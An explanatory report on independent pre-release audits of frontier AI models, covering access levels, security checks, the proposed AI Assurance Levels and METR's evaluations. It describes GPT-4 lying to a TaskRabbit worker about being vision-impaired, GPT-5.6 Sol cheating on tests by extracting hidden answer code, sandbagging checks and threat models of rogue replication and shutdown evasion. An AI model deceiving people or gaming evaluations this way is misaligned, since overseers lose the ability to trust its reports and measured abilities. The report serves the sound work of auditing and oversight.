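# Independent audits of AI models before release and their relation to security assessment

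## What a pre-release audit is, and three meanings of security assessment

In a pre-release audit of an AI model, an outside party checks a developer's claims, systems and practices before the developer releases the model to the public. The auditor judges them against stated criteria, which may come from the developer's own safety policy, a law or common industry practice. Most of the debate concerns "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop.

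According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, independent auditors had become a key part of plans to control frontier AI by September 2026, although the systems were changing faster than the methods for testing them. The word "audit" has no settled meaning. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a recent book's broad definition, which covers any rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims or standards around an AI system. Diakopoulos adds that an audit only supplies information, which others must then act on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, which requires the auditor to verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Much of the outside testing since 2023 would not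 meet this definition.

### Five activities in one imaginary release

Suppose that a company called Tarn is training a model, Tarn 4, for launch in June.

In January the training run is half finished. Every few days Tarn's engineers save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Tarn's staff run evaluations on these checkpoints. An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or tends to do: two hundred programs with hidden flaws, for example, and a count of how many flaws the model finds. The result is a measurement, and somebody still has to decide whether the number is acceptable. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for measuring companies as well as models.)

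In March Tarn's programmers start using the model at work, which is called internal deployment. The public cannot use Tarn 4 yet, but the model is already running commands on real computers, so an audit in the last week of May comes too late for anything that goes wrong in April. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment. Tarn also hires a security firm for a penetration test. With Tarn's permission and within agreed limits, the firm tries to break into the company's network and reach the model's weights. The firm is testing the company's computers, and its staff might never prompt the model.

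Red-teaming follows in April, when people inside and outside Tarn try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a weapon. The term has an older sense in cybersecurity, where a red team attacks an organisation's defences as an enemy would. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the 2023 document on that model's tests and safeguards, that it had used the term somewhat differently. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but even after a hundred failed attempts, another attacker might still find one.

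In May an outside auditor arrives. Tarn claims in its draft system card that a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, stops 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. Verification means checking whether a specific claim like this is true. The auditor repeats the test, reads the logs and makes sure that the tested classifier is the one Tarn will launch. The audit is broader and also covers Tarn's other claims and its safety policy. For this, the auditor may run new evaluations, read the minutes of the launch decision and use the results of the red team and the penetration test. The auditor then reports where the company meets the criteria and where it does not.

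Tarn launches in June and changes the model in July, after which the May findings might no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions fail. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

### First, second and third parties

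Tarn's own staff make a first-party assessment when they test the model. A bank that tries out Tarn 4 before signing a contract to build it into its services makes a second-party assessment, because it is outside the company but has a customer's stake in the deal. A third-party assessment comes from an outside organization with no stake in the result.

That last condition is hard to meet because the developer often chooses the evaluator and sets the terms, and may also pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also call for auditors' pay to depend less on the company being audited.

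Self-assessment has advantages. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared it with independent assessment in its accountability report of March 2024. According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), insiders have the relevant material at hand, and internal methods were more mature at the time than independent ones. A software industry group had also told the agency that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. But NTIA noted that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can happen when a launch date approaches and managers press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. They also point to problems that British and American government testers found before release and that the developers then fixed. NTIA concluded that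 both kinds of assessment matter, and that the internal work often serves as the starting point for the external.

### Levels of access

What an outsider can find depends on what the developer opens up. Tarn could offer any of the following, alone or together.

| What Tarn provides | What the evaluator can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Test the model and its safeguards as a customer meets them | Abilities that refusals and filters conceal |
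| An interface with safeguards off | Measure dangerous abilities without refusals | Abilities that further training would bring out |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Search for dormant abilities; see how easily refusals disappear | The model's inner workings |
| The weights | Study internal activity; run automated attacks that use it | Training data, methods and company decisions |
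| Internal documents and staff | Check data, code, earlier results and how decisions came about | Whatever the company holds back |

Switching the safeguards off matters because a model that declines to answer scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, whether or not it could have answered correctly.

Researchers usually classify access to a model by colour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to query the model. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and internal test results. White-box access does not replace this, because an evaluator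 with all of Tarn 4's weights still cannot tell from them alone how Tarn chose its data or why it approved the launch.

Researchers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say black-box access can include seeing the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. Brundage and colleagues class this as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also allow black-box tests with the classifiers disabled, so a report that gives only the access label doesn't tell readers which safeguards were on, which they need to know.

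Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Queries produce concrete evidence about the system, they work whatever the model's internal design, and the answers reflect how the system would behave in use. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Evaluators cannot cover all possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient, and the case for more access is stronger the more harm a missed ability could do.

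Time also limits what an evaluator can do. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. The British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or find out why a test failed.

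Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could leak methods for getting round the safeguards, misuse a version of the model that refuses no requests, or carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Even word probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model's design. They suggest remedies drawn largely from other industries, including temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the company's premises. An interface can also let evaluators run deep tests without being able to copy the weights.

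In November 2026, OpenAI promised four outside organisations access to its models and work, including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is the widest access reported so far. OpenAI will choose which employees some of these organisations may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

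### Three meanings of security assessment

"Security assessment" can refer to a check of the developer's own systems, of the model's resistance to attack, or of the model's usefulness to an attacker. The three checks can give different results for the same model.

A check of the company's systems tests whether an intruder could steal model weights or customer data, sabotage a model, or use the company's computing power. Theft of the weights is the most serious case, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The penetration test at Tarn is an example of this kind of check.

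Attacks on the model work through what it reads rather than through the company's network. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them while working for a user, who is often the victim.

The third kind of check tests whether the model could be a useful tool for attackers. OpenAI contracted outside cybersecurity experts to test GPT-4 for this. They found that the 2023 model could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough, but did poorly at building working exploits. It could draft realistic phishing messages when a person supplied background on the target.

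These last two checks need opposite safeguard settings. To learn whether Tarn 4 resists jailbreaks, the evaluator needs the version that customers will get, with every safeguard running. To learn how much it could help someone break into computer networks, the evaluator needs the safeguards off, because a model that refuses hacking tasks can score low whatever its ability. Brundage and colleagues therefore list access to the production version and access to a low-safeguard version as separate items. A high score with the safeguards off does not show that a customer could get the same help.

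A pre-release audit usually assesses how useful the model would be to attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that external tests of dangerous capabilities have become part of companies' risk assessments before deployment. Audits often cover attacks on the model too, by testing its safeguards. They are most likely to leave out the company's own defences, because evaluators can usually only send queries to the model. An evaluator with that access to Tarn 4 cannot find out who has the password to the server that stores it. To close this gap, Brundage and colleagues propose an audit that covers information security alongside deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

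### Published findings and published weights

"Openness" causes a similar confusion. It can mean that Tarn publishes the auditor's findings, or that it publishes the weights of Tarn 4, which would make Tarn 4 an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. A company can do either without the other, and it can release a model's weights without any outside test.

Publishing findings lets outsiders judge the audit. NTIA considered it critical to disclose an audit's scope and methods, because readers cannot otherwise compare audits. But a precise account of how an evaluator defeated a safeguard also shows others how to do it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. How much the public learns then depends on who decides what to redact.

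Publishing a model's weights changes what an audit examines. After such a release, any user can fine-tune the model or run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Auditors can test a closed model with its safeguards off and with fine-tuning to explore what might happen if the model were stolen or its safeguards failed, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can create these conditions. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to closed models and say that only some of it carries over to open-weight models.

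### From the GPT-4 test to the first government agreements

The best-known early case of outside testing before a release is GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the separate organisation METR. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about her team's work at ARC, Beth Barnes said that somebody should check whether a potentially dangerous system is safe before it is released.

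ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team connected the model to a simple program loop that let it execute code, and gave it tasks such as mounting a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiding its traces. In another task, the model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode became famous, but OpenAI reported that the preliminary tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

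That result came from limited testing. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

Some readers nevertheless took the exercise for an audit. On 30 May 2024 Barnes published a clarification that nobody should regard her organisation, METR, as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. She described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so the testers were neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what they found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to release, and the testers' access had been too limited for a proper evaluation. Her objections concern the terms of the work as much as its technical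 quality, so better tests alone would not have made it an audit.

*AI System Evaluations* (2024), part of the same March accountability report by the US agency NTIA, records that commenters disagreed about whether audits should be compulsory. Some doubted that independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria. Others feared "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look safer than it is. NTIA supported compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems, as far as regulators' powers allow, and held that an audit should at least be able to test a developer's claims about performance, limitations and internal controls.

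The first testing agreements between the US government and developers followed on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute, a new body within the Department of Commerce, would receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements gave outside testing a formal basis, which the GPT-4 exercise had lacked. That basis was weak, because the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

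## A proposal for graded audits: the AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors published a plan for turning outside tests of this kind into proper audits. They published it alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage had co-founded the year before. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), it was founded on the idea that AI companies should not judge their own work.

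AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors included employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance. Two of the paper's authors work for that company, and others work for the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. These authors know the subject well, but their employers would gain if audits became common.

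In an audit as the paper defines it, the auditor checks whether a company's safety and security claims are true and judges its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Without the second part, a company could pass by claiming very little. The plan applies to companies whose general-purpose models or systems are at most a year behind the best in the world.

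### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms) with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The four kinds covered every entry except those that did little damage and those that involved no frontier system, such as incidents with self-driving cars. The researchers left out broad social changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, to concentrate on harms that can be traced directly to a company's action or inaction.

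An auditor can be right about a model and still be wrong about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making one. Tarn, the imaginary developer, could run into all of them:

- The auditor examines the public version of Tarn 4 and never sees the version that Tarn's programmers use, which has wider permissions.
- After the audit, Tarn loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the findings describe a configuration that nobody uses any more.
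- The model refuses a harmful request in a single chat but does the work when a program splits the request into innocent-looking steps.
- Tarn protects its public interface well and its weights badly. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor has to look at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If Tarn cannot account for some of its computers, it may have lost track of its own work or be hiding a model. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge how far to trust its documents.

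The case for this wide scope rests mainly on reasoning and on experience in other industries. When the paper came out, its authors knew of no outsider who had explicitly assessed the safety culture of a frontier AI company.

### The four levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They do not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

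| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already | One organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Accredited auditors, with specialists where needed |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Several accredited auditors, whom an oversight body can inspect |
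| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the two upper levels assume that large investments begin soon.

Suppose Tarn claims that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon. The methods the paper lists for each level indicate what evidence Tarn's auditors would need, although the paper does not work through this claim itself.

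At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system. Tarn provides an interface to several versions of the model, with a visible chain of thought and filters the auditor can switch off. It also shares some internal documents and lets the auditor interview a few key staff. The auditor runs its own biology tests with the filters off to see what the model knows. Then it switches them on, and a small red team tries to extract the dangerous knowledge. If the red team fails, the auditor can report only that it found no way past the safeguards in, say, three weeks. The auditor also takes Tarn's word on much else, including that the tested filters are the ones customers will get, so it would probably miss a failed test that Tarn had hidden.

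AAL-2 covers the company's practices as well as its main systems, and the auditor relies mostly on evidence it has gathered itself. Tarn has to provide some access to the model's internals, samples of its training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and its unredacted safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor repeats a sample of Tarn's biology tests and looks for unfavourable results that Tarn left out. It also checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and confirms that the tested model is the one on sale. Staff from several departments explain how Tarn decided to launch, which may differ from the written policy. An audit like this should catch negligence and selective reporting, but it could still miss an unfiltered version that Tarn had built for one customer and never mentioned.

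For an AAL-3 audit, Tarn gives the auditors full access over several years to all its models, its training data and its internal messages about safety, and lets them examine any decision. The biology claim must stay true throughout. If an engineer weakens the filter, monitoring software flags the change, and the earlier finding is suspended until the auditors have reviewed the change. The auditors also track Tarn's computing power, so they would notice a large secret training run, and they check how well Tarn protects the weights from theft. Tarn might still deceive them by very sophisticated means, such as tampering with the monitoring software.

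At AAL-4 the auditors assume that Tarn will cheat if it can. The hardware produces cryptographic records that Tarn cannot secretly alter. Inspectors arrive at data centres at short notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. To support the biology claim, the auditors would need evidence that Tarn was not secretly running an unfiltered copy anywhere. Only entirely new evasion techniques, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography, should defeat this level of audit. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control and suggest that it might one day be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how to make safety tests proof against deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during it.

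Deeper access mainly helps auditors judge whether Tarn's evidence is honest and complete. It helps less in deciding whether the biology tests measure what a novice would need. A model might do badly on exam questions about pathogens and still be able to talk someone through a difficult laboratory step. Brundage and colleagues do expect auditors to check that tests measure what they are meant to, but the levels do not solve that problem, because an AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that Tarn ran a test exactly as it described even if the test was a poor one.

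The paper assigns AAL-1 to the best outside assessments of 2025, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The Decoder equated AAL-1 with the current state of testing in general, which is too generous because most evaluators then had only an ordinary user's access. Even AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean those that, in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not say who should move to AAL-3, or when. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to its own employees', a step towards what the higher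 levels require.

### Independence and the lessons of other industries

Good access is of little use if the auditor has reasons to please the company. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure, cooling-off periods, and a rule that lead auditors own no shares directly in a company they audit. An auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, and audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting. No firm should depend on one client for a large part of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, but that may be impractical in an industry with so few possible clients.

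At AAL-3, the audited company is no longer allowed to pay for its audit. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. The paper does not recommend one of these options over the others because there is little evidence about which works best.

Financial auditing shows why these rules matter. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, so it could have lost a lot of income by being strict. Enron's collapse led to a US law on auditor independence and a new body that inspects auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. But its inspectors have kept finding careless work and procedures that auditors followed mechanically.

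Aviation has a far better safety record than most industries, but it also shows what can happen when a company checks itself. The US regulator had handed over so much work to Boeing that the company certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

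Demand from retailers, insurers and buyers helped to create a large testing industry for consumer products. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. But voluntary demand has often been too weak to bring in every manufacturer, so governments have had to make testing compulsory. The European Union lets manufacturers declare for themselves that many products meet the rules, but requires an accredited outsider to examine high-risk ones. The AALs follow similar reasoning and reserve the most expensive scrutiny for cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

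AI auditors have much less research to rely on than auditors in these industries. Food safety, another of the paper's examples, draws on more than a century of research into what makes people ill.

### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, takes a more limited position in its report on third-party assessments. The report describes developers using outside assessment "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It explicitly excludes broader auditing from its scope.

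According to the Forum, an outsider can help a developer in three ways. It can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or checking the reasoning from results to conclusion. It can test the robustness of that conclusion with different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. It can also supply expertise or staff the developer lacks. For Tarn's biology claim, a confirming assessor might check whether the test questions cover the laboratory steps that experts expect to stop a novice. A red team could test robustness by trying to get past the filters, and a biosecurity specialist could design a new test for Tarn to use. The Forum considers limited confirmation sufficient for models far from a dangerous threshold.

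Both documents treat outside assessment as an addition to internal safety work and acknowledge that there are few qualified assessors and no settled technical standards. They disagree about how much control the developer should have. Under the Forum's approach, the developer chooses the question and provides only the minimum information necessary, while protecting its weights and training data. The AALs let the auditor widen the inquiry when something looks wrong and, at the higher levels, see the weights and training data. The Forum would also accept some open-ended assessments by a developer's own staff if they were sufficiently independent of the team whose work they checked, whereas Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough.

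There is a reasonable case for the Forum's approach. A narrow question is easier to answer well, fewer secrets leave the company, and scarce specialists can work on the models that need them most. But the approach works only if the developer knows where its problems are and is willing to show them. The Forum notes that documents describe how a company meant a system to work, which may differ from how it actually works. If Tarn asks only for a review of its biology filter, the auditors won't look at the unfiltered version on Tarn's programmers' computers.

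### Is auditing premature?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI when their paper appeared. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. They concede that these organisations could not cope if every developer asked for the highest level at once. They believe that the lower levels could cover most of the industry if specialists teamed up with accounting, law and security firms, and if academics trained as part-time auditors. That seems plausible for interviews and document checks, but less so for tests of biological risk or deception, because few people combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

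The lack of settled standards is harder to deal with. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Until such standards exist, Brundage and colleagues would measure companies against their own policies, existing laws and good practice, keeping the goals of audits fixed but updating the methods as AI changes. They admit that most laws only require a company to have some kind of safety policy, and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague. An auditor might therefore certify that a company had followed a weak policy.

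The tests themselves are also immature. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the paper, believes nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. These are good reasons to distrust a confident statement that a model is safe, but they matter less for other parts of an audit. An auditor can find out whether Tarn ran the tests it reported, or whether a manager overruled the safety team, without any new science.

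Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which can easily afford the fees for AAL-1 or AAL-2, although staff time and delays add to the cost. For a small start-up, the same fees could be a reason not to launch a product, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in September 2026 of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If audits remain voluntary, however, careful companies bear a cost that careless rivals avoid. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow.

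Audits can become box-ticking because companies learn to satisfy whatever an auditor measures. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the oversight board for financial audits. It could have a second team repeat an audit and withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. But the financial board's inspections suggest that such a body can expose mechanical auditing without ending it.

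Competition between auditors could make this worse. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and could go to a more compliant agency when an analyst refused to give a package of loans the top rating. The agencies' government certification did not prevent this. Scholl was criticizing a different plan, for government-licensed auditors, but his argument also applies to the lower AALs, where the company may still choose and pay its auditor. These are the only levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, but in October evaluators were still signing contracts with the companies they evaluated, as Jefferson Public Radio reported.

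Even an accurate audit may change nothing, and the levels give an auditor no power to stop a launch. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology's paper, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, and look to insurers, government buyers and whistleblower protections to help make companies act on the findings.

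Whether to start now or wait depends largely on which mistake would be worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States began requiring approval of new medicines only after a poisonous drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and they do not want to wait for an AI disaster before acting. But starting early could also do harm if people trust a weak audit too much. Many people already believe that a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, which auditors have never promised. The AAL labels are supposed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but a customer who hears that a model has passed an audit may not ask at which level.

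## METR's assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models

METR, which grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 in 2023, has since examined many models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work is an example of outside assessment at about AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels. METR takes no payment from AI companies. But according to NPR, it depends on them for access to unreleased models and for some free computing power when it uses their products, and it admits that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

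### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR assessed GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It wanted to know whether the model, or a somewhat better successor, could contribute to a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. METR thought the abilities needed for such a catastrophe were still far off, so it looked for abilities that would appear earlier and make one much more plausible.

METR defines two of these threats in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model that it tested three months after GPT-5. METR would consider automated AI research dangerous if it made researchers more than ten times as fast as they are without AI. Rogue replication would require a model to acquire and keep computers and money, and to evade attempts to shut it down. METR also considered whether GPT-5 could sabotage work at OpenAI. Other outside groups tested how well GPT-5 could plan laboratory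 work and carry out cyberattacks.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints and some of the company's own test results. Some could also use versions with fewer safeguards, and some, including METR, could read the model's chain of thought. METR used another AI system to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the search helped show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and also found many cases of cheating.

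Some facts about a model do not show up in any test. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its chain of thought, METR would have found nothing there either way. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm. The exact wording for GPT-5 is not public, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar list that Anthropic received. The developer has to confirm, for example, that:

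- it did not train the model to hide a dangerous ability;
- it did not penalise the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought;
- METR knows about every tool or technique that unlocks abilities the model would otherwise lack;
- nobody saw the model deliberately fail tests at any point in training.

OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its GPT-5 results, but such answers are only statements by the company. When OpenAI gave similar assurances about Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had not verified them and was assuming they were true.

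Before publication, METR removed further details of the checklist, some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it sent OpenAI on 1 August. METR's Lucas Sato listed these redactions in an online comment and said none affected the conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check his claim, and without the checklist's wording they cannot tell how specific OpenAI's promises were.

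The Codex-Max evaluation shows how tight the schedule can be. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and learned on 11 November which checkpoint was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's main measurement was GPT-5's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

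METR's researchers started by timing skilled people, with an average of about five years' experience, on software tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the one file name that belongs to a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 40 minutes and the other in 90, the task counts as 60 minutes, because 40 × 90 = 60 × 60. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks themselves because they had no human timings for them.

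The model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. Because of the logarithms, going from ten minutes to twenty counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

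Suppose that Tarn 4, the imaginary model from earlier, has a horizon of one hour, and that *β* is 0.7 with logarithms to base 2. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Tarn 4's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

Tarn 4's 80% horizon is only about 15 minutes. GPT-5 had a similar gap between its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon of 26 minutes. GPT-5 failed about half of the tasks that took people around two hours, so the 50% figure does not mean that it could work reliably for that long. The method also ignores how long the model takes.

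The result also depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When METR compared people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a staff member 24 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's figure, because a set of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

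### From the time horizon to a judgement of risk

METR concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to either automated AI research or rogue replication, unless progress broke sharply from its trend. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that such a definition is circular, because it limits in advance the improvement being forecast. Its forecast for Codex-Max instead covered the next six months.

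METR measured Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It allowed for OpenAI having used an equally capable model internally for two months, then assumed growth near the fastest rate that past data made plausible, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. At least in some areas, checking code in detail probably takes people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require them to hand almost all the work to AI with little checking.

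The forecast was reasonably accurate for at least one later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon METR measured at about 6 hours. The judgement about danger is harder to check because no experiment has established how long a model's horizon must be before it can speed up research tenfold. METR therefore had to rely on its experience of what earlier models did in practice.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

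In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It had also updated its answers to key questions from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a usable number because the model cheated too often. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

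METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting these attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

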